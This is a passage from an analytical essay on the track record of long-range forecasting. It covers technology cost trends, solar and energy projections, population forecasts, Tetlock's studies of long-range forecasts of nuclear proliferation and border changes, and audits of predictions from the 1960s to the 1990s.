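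For solar modules, the natural logarithm of cost falls by 0.10 a year, with $s = 0.15$. Suppose we have 20 years of data and forecast 20 years ahead. The central forecast is that the logarithm falls by $20 \times 0.10 = 2$, which means that cost falls by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The variance is $0.0225 \times (20 + 20) = 0.9$, so the standard deviation is 0.95, or a factor of about 2.6 either way. Something that costs $100 now would cost $13.50 on the central forecast, with a one-standard-deviation range from about $5 to $35.

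Even that band is too narrow. The squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for these runs, which they chose to match the observed errors. In the same example, this widens the band to a factor of 3.6 either way, or from about $4 to $49.

| Horizon | Central forecast: cost falls by a factor of | Band, simple formula | Band, corrected formula | Chance that the cost has not fallen at all, corrected formula |
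|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6 | ×/÷ 1.5 | ×/÷ 1.6 | 15% |
| 10 years | 2.7 | ×/÷ 1.8 | ×/÷ 2.2 | 10% |
| 20 years | 7.4 | ×/÷ 2.6 | ×/÷ 3.6 | 6% |
| 30 years | 20 | ×/÷ 3.7 | ×/÷ 5.8 | 4% |

Over longer horizons, the direction of change is safer to predict, but the level is harder. Using 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond forecast only about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

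Using such a trend to predict a date is much riskier. Suppose people will adopt the technology in the example once its cost has fallen to a quarter of today's. This takes 14 years on the central forecast, and about 9 or 25 years at the edges of the simple error band. The 30% rule that Mullins applied to old forecasts would allow an error of only four years either way, so an auditor could mark the predicted date wrong even though the trend had stayed inside its band throughout.

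Farmer and Lafond detected no bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast, but few of the records were long enough to test this.

### Experts against extrapolation

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested whether extrapolation does worse than expert judgment at forecasting the costs of six energy technologies. They took probability ranges from past expert surveys, produced other ranges from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws using data available in earlier years, and compared both with actual costs in 2019.

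The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which tended to be too narrow. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both sets of forecasts were too pessimistic. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the climate research centre where one of the team worked, the central forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies.

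Meng's team suggest that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector during those years. If so, the six results are not independent evidence. The longest forecast horizon was only ten years, and the team warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

Experts also sometimes err on the optimistic side. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Adjusting those forecasts on the assumption that experts underestimate progress would have made them worse.

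Experts may be more useful when asked about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much it needed customising for each site. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method is promising for forecasting young technologies without a long price record, but three cases are few, and a wide range overlaps easily.

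Forecasters also have more modelling choices to make when a technology is young. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. It keeps the assumed learning rate fixed and varies other assumptions, such as whether experience with one design lowers the cost of another. The cost projections still differ materially. An error band that reflects only uncertainty about the learning rate omits the uncertainty from these other assumptions.

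### Solar power: the price and the amount installed

The best-known failures in solar forecasting are forecasts of how much solar people would install, which are claims about use even though they are expressed as numbers. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected in the central scenario of its 2018 *World Energy Outlook* that yearly solar installations would decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that by 2025 the world was on course to install nearly 600 gigawatts (GW) in a single year, compared with 109 GW in 2019.

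The IEA repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that plots successive IEA projections against the outcome. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then drew a roughly flat line from there. Researchers at LUT University in Finland later examined every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and found that even the most progressive scenarios had vastly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025).

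*Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook*, from the Canadian think tank IISD, notes that the outlook presents scenarios, each with its own assumptions about policy. The agency's defenders can therefore say that these were never forecasts, and that a scenario's figures can't be right or wrong if governments adopt stronger policies than it assumes. That is a fair defence of one scenario in one year, but a weaker one of three decades of misses in the same direction. It also doesn't cover the IEA's separate renewables reports, which do contain forecasts.

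One of those forecasts failed within months. In 2020 the IEA expected annual solar installations to fall to just over 90 GW, from 109 GW in 2019, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* (2021). Installations instead rose to around 135 GW, by the IEA's later count in PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). The agency had expected the pandemic to hit renewable energy badly, but most of the disruption was over after the first quarter, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021).

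Simple extrapolation would not have solved the problem, because it errs in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond extended solar energy's exponential growth trend and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of energy use, so the extrapolation will be far too high. Farmer and Lafond gave the figure only as a rough illustration, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

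The number of solar panels installed depends far more on what people and governments decide than the price of a panel does. Installing panels requires permits, grid connections, finance and willing buyers. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* attributes the difficulty of projecting the spread of small-scale technologies such as solar panels and heat pumps to these non-technical factors, which vary from country to country. Panel prices and installations both have long numerical series, so a long series is not enough to make a trend claim reliable.

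Errors about installation can also cause errors about cost. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price of a solar panel by 20%. A forecaster who expects one doubling will predict that a $100 panel falls to $80. If production doubles three times, the price falls to $51. The forecast is then more than 50% too high, even though the forecaster used the correct learning rate of 20%. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) argue in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that traditional energy models have underestimated how much renewable energy would be installed and overestimated its price.

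The pessimism about cost seems to persist. *Clean technology cost projections*, which compiles recent projections, cites evidence that many remain too high for solar panels and batteries. Current forecasts of installations are harder to judge, because growth has to slow at some point and a flat forecast will then be right. The IEA's 2025 outlook again projects nearly flat annual installations, averaging 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035 depending on the scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This looks like the agency's old mistake, but it also cut its forecast for renewable growth from 2025 to 2030 by 5% because it expected less solar.

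### How trends break

Some trends run into physical limits. Around 2013, fuel made up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal had no downward trend. A typical plant turned about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Even doubling that share to two-thirds, which would be a spectacular achievement, would only halve the fuel needed per unit of electricity. The cost of solar modules halves about every seven and a half years. The breakdown of coal power's costs was enough to show, without a price series, that they could not keep falling as solar's did.

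In other cases the trend continues but stops measuring what people care about. For decades, smaller transistors also meant faster computers, for a reason that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. When engineers shrank every dimension by a factor $k$, the capacitance fell by $k$. They could also lower the voltage by $k$ and raise the clock speed by $k$. Power per transistor then fell by $k^2$:

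$$\frac{C}{k}\cdot\frac{V^2}{k^2}\cdot kf = \frac{CV^2f}{k^2}.$$

The transistor's area fell by $k^2$ too, so a chip of the same size ran faster without getting hotter. This is *Dennard scaling*.

Dennard scaling ended around 2005, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without too much current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors' dimensions by a factor of $k$ and raising the clock speed by the same factor leaves the power per transistor unchanged. Because $k^2$ times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat from that area rises by a factor of $k^2$. Clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, which speeds up only work that a program can split among them.

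Moore's original trend in transistor counts continued. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside their error band. Someone who had extrapolated transistor counts in 2000 to predict how fast ordinary programs would run in 2015 would have been right about the counts but wrong about the speed.

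Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, whose disputed hit rates the previous section covered, relied on a bolder extrapolation. He held that computing power grows double-exponentially, meaning that the growth rate itself increases. To support this, he plotted computing hardware on a log scale, included a point from before silicon chips, and drew what looks like a cubic curve through the data. The early point came from a different technology with a slower trend, and including it helped bend the later end of the curve upward. Many chip engineers already expected Dennard scaling to end soon.

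Earlier work cited by Nagy and colleagues supports Kurzweil's claim that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. But forecasting further acceleration requires a reason to expect it to continue. Without one, the forecast can fail in the same way as the combined formula that Nagy's team had to drop.

Kurzweil took the same approach to life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. The actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the US. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths, which doesn't show that anyone can extend the lives of old people.

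### Trends that nobody tests

The hindcasts probably make extrapolation look better than it is, because of how Farmer and Lafond selected the technologies. They started with 66 price series and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and gas pipelines. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they used the whole record to decide, including the years they treated as unknown in the hindcasts. Someone making a forecast in the middle of one of those records could not have excluded it so easily.

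Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on the choice of technologies by repeating the analysis with a random half of the 53 left out. The pattern of errors hardly changed. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a small group of technologies, but the check can't detect a bias that all 53 share.

Nagy's team included technologies whether or not they had improved, but only if they had at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data. This excluded any product that companies abandoned after four years. The data also contain few technologies whose production fell substantially, which are the cases where a forecaster would most like to know what happens to costs.

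Selection is stronger outside research, where people usually hear of a trend because it has lasted. Suppose the costs of 100 technologies have no trend and change randomly each year with $s = 0.15$. Over any five years, about seven of them will fall by an average of at least 10% a year by chance. Someone who looks through all 100 and extrapolates the steepest fall will forecast another large one, although the best forecast is no change. A short record therefore deserves more trust if the forecaster chose the technology before looking at its prices.

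## Population, energy demand, borders and nuclear weapons

A country's energy use, population and borders usually change slowly, as does the number of countries with nuclear weapons, and all of these depend on human decisions. Energy forecasts did badly, population forecasts did well in some ways and badly in others, and specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons quite well 25 years ahead. This is not the pattern we would expect if numbers made forecasts reliable. In that case, forecasts of energy use and population should have done better than yes-or-no claims about borders and nuclear weapons.

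### US energy use in 2000

American energy forecasters of the 1970s often chose 2000 as their target year. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared such forecasts with the outcome. The US used 103 exajoules (EJ) of primary energy in 2000, which means energy in fuels and other sources before anyone converts it to electricity. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules.) A government review had summarised dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. Craig and colleagues give exact figures for four well-known forecasts:

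| Forecast | Made in | Energy use in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 EJ | +37% |
| Dupree and West, US government | 1972 | 201 EJ | +95% |
| Dupree's revision | 1975 | 172 EJ | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 EJ | +63% |

Dupree and West made the last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo. They assumed that energy use would grow by 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades, but it grew by an average of about 1.1% a year. Over 28 years, that difference made their forecast for 2000 nearly twice the actual figure. Their forecast implies a starting level of about 75 EJ, and a forecast of no change from that level would have been only 27% too low.

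For several decades before 1973, US energy use rose in step with the economy, and forecasters expected this to continue. That year, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo. Energy prices rose, governments adopted efficiency policies, and people found ways to get the same output from less energy. The economy also grew more slowly than forecasters had assumed.

Bad price forecasts explain only part of the error. Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast of energy consumption in 2000 was more than 60% too high, even though the prices they assumed, roughly $25 for a barrel of oil and 6 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, were about right. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this type give the right consumption for 2000 only when given prices several times higher than the real ones. The modellers had estimated people's response to prices from earlier data, and these estimates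 left out much of the new technology that high prices would encourage. Much of the resulting gain in efficiency lasted after prices fell.

Giving a range instead of a single number didn't help much. According to the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Background Materials for a Workshop on Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting* (2013), even the forecasters who gave fairly wide ranges for 2000 missed the actual value.

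Two forecasts look successful if only their totals are checked, but both were wrong about how energy use would change. In a famous 1976 forecast, the physicist Amory Lovins described a "soft path" on which the US would use energy much more efficiently and switch to renewable sources. His total for 2000 was very close, but he had energy use falling by then, while it actually rose by 1.7% a year during the 1990s. He also expected no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the US had. The 1963 forecast in the table was also lucky. It was about right for 1980 because energy use grew faster than expected before the embargo and more slowly afterwards.

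These dozens of wrong forecasts are weaker evidence against energy forecasting than they seem. Most of the forecasters missed the same change, so their errors are closer to one large failure than to many independent ones. Some forecasts also influenced policy and may have helped prevent the growth they predicted.

Forecasters did better when they looked at what people used energy for. By the late 1970s, nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning. The California Energy Commission reasoned that demand from new air conditioners could not keep growing as before, so it forecast slower growth in electricity use. The forecast was right, and Californians used about as much electricity for home air conditioning in 1999 as in 1975. The argument could have failed if people had built much larger houses or kept them much cooler, but the commission had a reason to expect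 the trend to end.

Some energy numbers had hardly any analysis behind them. In 1973 President Nixon announced a plan to end US oil imports by 1980, with a chart of the path to zero. *What Can History Teach Us?*, one of whose authors worked in Washington at the time, confirms that the chart was a sketch to support a policy goal. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984) complains that listeners put more trust in a speaker who uses numbers, even if they wouldn't notice the difference between three million and three billion.

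### Population totals and birth rates

Population forecasts have an advantage that energy forecasts lack, which is that most of the people who will be alive in 20 years are alive already. Forecasters start from the current population and update it each year:

$$P_{t+1} = P_t + \text{births} - \text{deaths} + \text{net immigration}$$

They do this separately for each age group, because 30-year-olds have more children than 60-year-olds and are less likely to die. In most years births, deaths and migration are small compared with the existing population, so even a large error in one of them changes the total slowly.

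Suppose a country has 300 million people and a forecaster expects four million births a year, but births turn out to be 10% lower. After ten years the country has four million fewer people than forecast, an error of little more than 1%. After 20 years the error in the total is still under 3%, but there are 10% fewer people under 20 than forecast, which matters a lot for planning schools. The error then starts to compound, because the people who weren't born don't have children.

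Forecasts for older age groups stay reliable for longer. A National Academies review found that for the first 75 years, projections of the population over 75 depend mostly on assumed death rates, while projections of the population under five depend mostly on assumed birth rates. Keyfitz thought that demographers essentially knew the population for the next five years and could not know it for the 22nd century, so the difficult forecasts are those for the years in between.

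American forecasters repeatedly missed changes in the birth rate. According to an article on the sociology site The Society Pages, forecasters in the 1930s missed the baby boom because they assumed that the low fertility of the time would last. The National Academies' review found that projections of the total US population were generally too low until the mid-1950s and then too high until around 1970. Forecasters seem to have expected first low and then high birth rates to continue. Projections made after 1970 came quite close to the outcomes.

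The Census Bureau staff paper *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections* compares 17 of the bureau's forecasts, with starting years from 1947 to 1994, with what happened up to 20 years later. The forecasters failed to foresee turning points, especially in fertility and immigration, and their assumptions were often less accurate than assuming constant rates. The forecasts of the 1990s were much better, but the paper attributes this mostly to steadier birth, death and migration rates.

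The paper's assessment looks harsher partly because it scores forecasts of the growth rate instead of the total. If the population in the example above was expected to grow by 2.5 million a year, an error of 400,000 births is 16% of the expected growth but only about 0.1% of the population. A forecaster can therefore get the total nearly right for decades without any skill at predicting how it will change.

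Over a century, a population projection can depend more on its assumptions than on the current population. Around 2000, the Census Bureau projected that the US population would double during the century to almost 600 million. The bureau's *The Direction of Fertility in the United States* reports that some experts questioned its assumption that fertility would remain somewhat above its level at the time. According to Robinson's *Population Projections*, the bureau's 2023 projections show the population peaking at 369 million in 2080 and falling to 366 million by 2100. It is too early to score either projection, but they differ by more than 200 million people.

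### Why assumptions matter more than models

In *Forecasting*, the political scientist William Ascher (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts about population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that accuracy depended mainly on the forecasters' core assumptions, meaning their basic beliefs about the conditions in which a trend would develop, and much less on how sophisticated their models were. A model only works out what its assumptions imply. If a forecaster wrongly assumes that birth rates will stay low, dividing the population into more age groups won't correct the error.

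The energy forecasts show the same thing. Dupree's 1975 revision adjusted a simple trend for higher prices and new policies, while Hudson and Jorgenson used an elaborate economic model four years later. The two forecasts for 2000 differed by about 2%, and both were more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues also describe a multi-year, multimillion-dollar study of future energy supply at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria. A visiting researcher, Will Keepin, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its input assumptions.

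Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, warns that making a model more complex by adding poorly understood factors can increase its error and make its uncertainty harder to assess. He also notes that some methods work well in one period and badly in another. Extrapolation, for example, looks good in a calm period, so people who audit forecasts from that period will recommend it for the next one.

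*Assumption drag* is Ascher's term for continuing to rely on an assumption after evidence has shown it to be outdated, which is different from failing to foresee a change. A demographer in 1935 had little reason to expect a baby boom, but one who still assumed 1930s birth rates several years into the boom was ignoring available data.

A more recent example is the Census Bureau's 2012 projections. US births began to fall after 2007, but the projections failed to account for the continuing fall, according to Demo Memo's *Census Bureau Projects Fewer Births* (2014), and put births in 2015 at 4.29 million. In 2014 the bureau cut this to 4.00 million. It made similar cuts of 200,000 to 400,000 a year through 2060, which removed nearly 15 million births in total. The actual number in 2015 was about 3.98 million, so the outdated assumption caused almost all of the original error.

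The bureau might have had a reason to wait, since births often fall in a recession and recover afterwards. Forecasters must always decide whether a new change will last. But they can at least compare each assumption with the latest data before publishing, which takes much less work than building a better model.

### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock's study of expert judgment mostly covered events one to five years ahead. Specialists had trouble beating simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader and government policy. Tetlock also asked small groups for longer-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored these in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last target date passed in 2022.

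Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four people made forecasts in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession (some could count as both). The others were well-educated generalists. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would declare that it had nuclear weapons, and confirm it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would secede.

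India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Since Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, the right answer was "yes" for five of the 42 nuclear questions at 25 years, and for nine of the 40 border questions.

The table gives average Brier scores, for which lower is better. "No change" means answering 0% to every question. "True frequency" means answering every question with the percentage of events that happened over that horizon, which nobody could have known in advance.

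| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| True frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| True frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

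The nuclear specialists only matched a forecast of "no change" at five years, when almost nothing had happened. At 10 and 25 years, they did much better than both baselines and the generalists. For the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to test weapons and 9% to the others. The generalists gave 52% and 13%.

The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. This is some evidence against the worry that specialists exaggerate the dangers they study.

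The border specialists had no such advantage over the generalists. In 25-year forecasts, they gave the changes that happened an average probability of 37%, slightly less than the generalists' 41%. Both groups gave an average of 14% to the changes that didn't happen. Both also beat the baselines, so borders were partly predictable. As the forecast horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

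In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured how well the forecasters ranked the cases. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability of change to a randomly chosen case that changed than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

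These results are impressive, but every correct forecast of a new nuclear power was about one of the same three countries. The statistical test of the specialists' advantage treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, even though a forecaster who was right about North Korea over ten years was very likely to be right about it over 25. The advantage is therefore less certain than the test suggests.

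The result also depends somewhat on how close history came to going differently. The specialists gave Iran an average chance of 52% of having declared nuclear weapons within 25 years, but it did not. When Tetlock's team rescored the forecasts as if Iran had done so, the specialists' lead grew slightly. When the team also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as having declared nuclear weapons, the lead shrank but did not disappear.

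Tetlock's team list several weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, the test of expertise was crude, and forecasters had only about a minute for each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had also picked slow-changing outcomes to give long-range forecasters a chance. They say that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." We shouldn't expect similar scores for forecasts of wars, elections, new laws or how governments will treat AI.

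The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show how much a score can depend on luck. Nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and generalists gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. We can't tell from a single 25-year period which group was closer to the true risk.

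### How small risks add up

Forecasts of rare events over long periods require some arithmetic that people often get wrong. Suppose the chance of an event is $f$ in each period, and each period is independent of the others. The chance that it doesn't happen in one period is $1-f$, so the chance that it doesn't happen in any of $T$ periods is $(1-f)^T$. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

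$$P = 1-(1-f)^T.$$

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks overstates this at 100%, and averaging them greatly understates it at 1%. The 1% yearly risk is an illustration, not an estimate by Tetlock's team.

They used the formula to check whether the forecasters' answers were consistent. If the risk stays constant, an event with a 20% chance of happening in five years has a 36% chance in ten years and a 67% chance in 25. The forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, and compounding fitted their answers better than simple addition. But those who started at 10% or more usually raised their estimates by less than the formula implies. The nuclear specialists' answers came closest to the formula. A forecaster can have a good reason to depart from it, such as expecting the danger to pass.

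The formula also shows why rounding to zero was a problem. A forecaster who thought an event had a 4% chance in five years had to answer 0%, but a constant risk of that size gives an 18% chance over 25 years.

Predictions of no change become less reliable for the same reason. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change within 25 years, which implies a risk of about 1% a year for each. At that rate, a prediction that a border will stay the same has a 95% chance of being right for five years, 78% for 25 years and 37% for a century. People can therefore look much better at predicting politics in an audit of five-year forecasts than in an audit of 25-year forecasts.

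### What makes slow-changing outcomes predictable

Forecasts of population totals were more reliable than forecasts of birth rates, although both were numerical and came from the same forecasters. The existing population limits how fast the total can change, while couples can start having fewer children within a year or two. The difference in reliability therefore comes from inertia rather than from the use of numbers.

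Nuclear weapons and borders are both political subjects, and in 1997 the same people answered both sets of questions in the same way. Both change rarely, so inertia doesn't explain why specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose comments Tetlock's team replied to, suggests that the difference is "causal regularity". A country needs particular materials, skills and facilities to build a nuclear weapon, and its leaders need a strong enough reason to accept the drawbacks. Specialists knew these conditions and could check them for each country. Borders change for many different reasons, and few people know the politics of Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus equally well.

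One forecaster's reasoning from 1997 shows how this knowledge helped. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces held them back, and then looked for places where those forces were weak. India and Pakistan seemed about to declare their weapons, and North Korea seemed 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan held their tests in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. Generalists may have relied more on the idea that threatened countries with enough money and technology will build nuclear weapons. They gave higher probabilities than the specialists did to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which built any.

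Inertia makes a forecast accurate, but it helps a "no change" baseline just as much. Population has plenty of inertia, yet the Census Bureau's forecasts were often less accurate than simply assuming constant rates. Knowing what causes a change can help a forecaster beat the baseline, as the nuclear specialists did, or recognize when a trend is about to end, as the California Energy Commission did.

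Treisman proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new forecasts. Tetlock's team suggest a test covering 2024 to 2049, in which some generalists would get a checklist of the conditions for building nuclear weapons. If the explanation is right, the checklist should make them much better at forecasting new nuclear powers, while a similar checklist for border changes should help much less.

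## Which technologies would exist by the target year

Tetlock's nuclear specialists already knew that nuclear weapons worked. Most technology forecasters lack that advantage, because a capability claim is usually about a machine or method that nobody has built yet. Albright's audit of Kahn and Wiener covers such claims over 33 years, and an audit by two US Army scientists covers military ones over 20 to 30 years. In both, forecasts of information technology came true much more often than forecasts of physical technology. The reason is less clear, as is how much credit the forecasters deserve.

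### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn made his name as a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation and cofounded his own think tank, the Hudson Institute, in 1961. *The Year 2000*, which he wrote with Anthony Wiener, lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". According to Muehlhauser, Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each item independently on a five-point scale:

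1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed.

This rule has odd effects because the scale combines whether something happened with how impressive it was to foresee it. If seven judges answer "Okay" and one answers "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. If four answer "Bingo" and four answer "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, although half the judges think it hasn't happened.

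But other people who checked the book got similar results. The futurist Andy Hines reviewed the same hundred items and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from across the whole book, using a rule about dates, and passed 12 (38%).

These were the four best-rated and four worst-rated items on Albright's scale:

| Best rated | Worst rated |
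|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining, power generation and other uses |
| Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles |
| Many applications for lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent) | Human hibernation for hours or days |

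Albright also sorted the list into nine fields, including transport, materials, health, defence and lifestyle. The hit rate was 80% for computers and communication, and no higher than about 50% for any other field.

*The Year 2000* may have been no more insightful about computers than about transport. According to *The future is not what it used to be*, someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than happened, and Kahn's institute made that projection. Electronics was the one large exception. If Kahn and Wiener were equally optimistic about every field, they would have scored well in whichever one advanced fastest. The 80% would then be evidence that computing progressed quickly, but not that its progress was easier to foresee.

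### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of their hundred innovations "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" that it would arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of these estimates. One of the two readings Muehlhauser considers is that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. In that case they were hugely overconfident, more so than untrained people, who are typically right 70–80% of the time when they claim 90% confidence on general-knowledge questions.

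Alternatively, Kahn and Wiener may have meant that 90 to 95 of the items each had a "great likelihood", which Muehlhauser suggests could mean a probability of 65–90%. Too few items came true even on this reading. If 90 items each had a 65% chance, about 59 should have come true, even if the other ten all failed.

Muehlhauser leans towards the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely but important possibilities". Kahn and Wiener called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, each of its hundred items had a probability above 83%.

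That last step assumes that the two lists don't overlap, but the authors may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole. They also denied that the book tried to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in it that read most naturally as predictions. They were probably still overconfident, because even if all of Hines's close cases count as successes, 74% of the list came true, not 83%.

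Many of the misses could come from one mistaken assumption, that rapid progress would continue in every field. A single mistaken assumption could also explain many of the misses in the energy forecasts of the 1970s.

### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher score for a different set of forecasts. Kott and Perconti, who led the US Army Research Laboratory as chief scientist and director, looked for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020. They used a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a US Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. From these they extracted 81 statements about ground warfare, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided", and left out any that were too vague to judge. They also removed caveats, so a technology that the forecaster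 called possible if research went well became one that "will" be available.

Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), each assessing only statements in fields they knew. Every statement got at least four assessments. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

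A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built the system and proved it in tests and demonstrations, or if the system was on sale or in experimental use. Kott and Perconti did not require any army to have adopted it, because they wanted to judge forecasts of technology separately from forecasts of politics, and armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment.

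The scores varied widely by category:

| Category | Statements | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | **38** | **0.87** |
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |
| **Physical** | **43** | **0.65** |
| Weapons for targets out of sight, such as guided missiles | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
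| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight, such as guns and lasers | 9 | 0.50 |

To test whether the gap between 0.87 and 0.65 could be due to chance, Kott and Perconti converted the scores into hits and misses. When they counted a score of 0.5 or more as a hit, 36 of the 38 information statements succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. If both kinds were equally easy to forecast, a gap at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand (*P* = 0.0044). When they counted only scores above 0.5, the figures were 32 of 38 and 27 of 43, and the evidence for a difference was weaker (*P* = 0.035).

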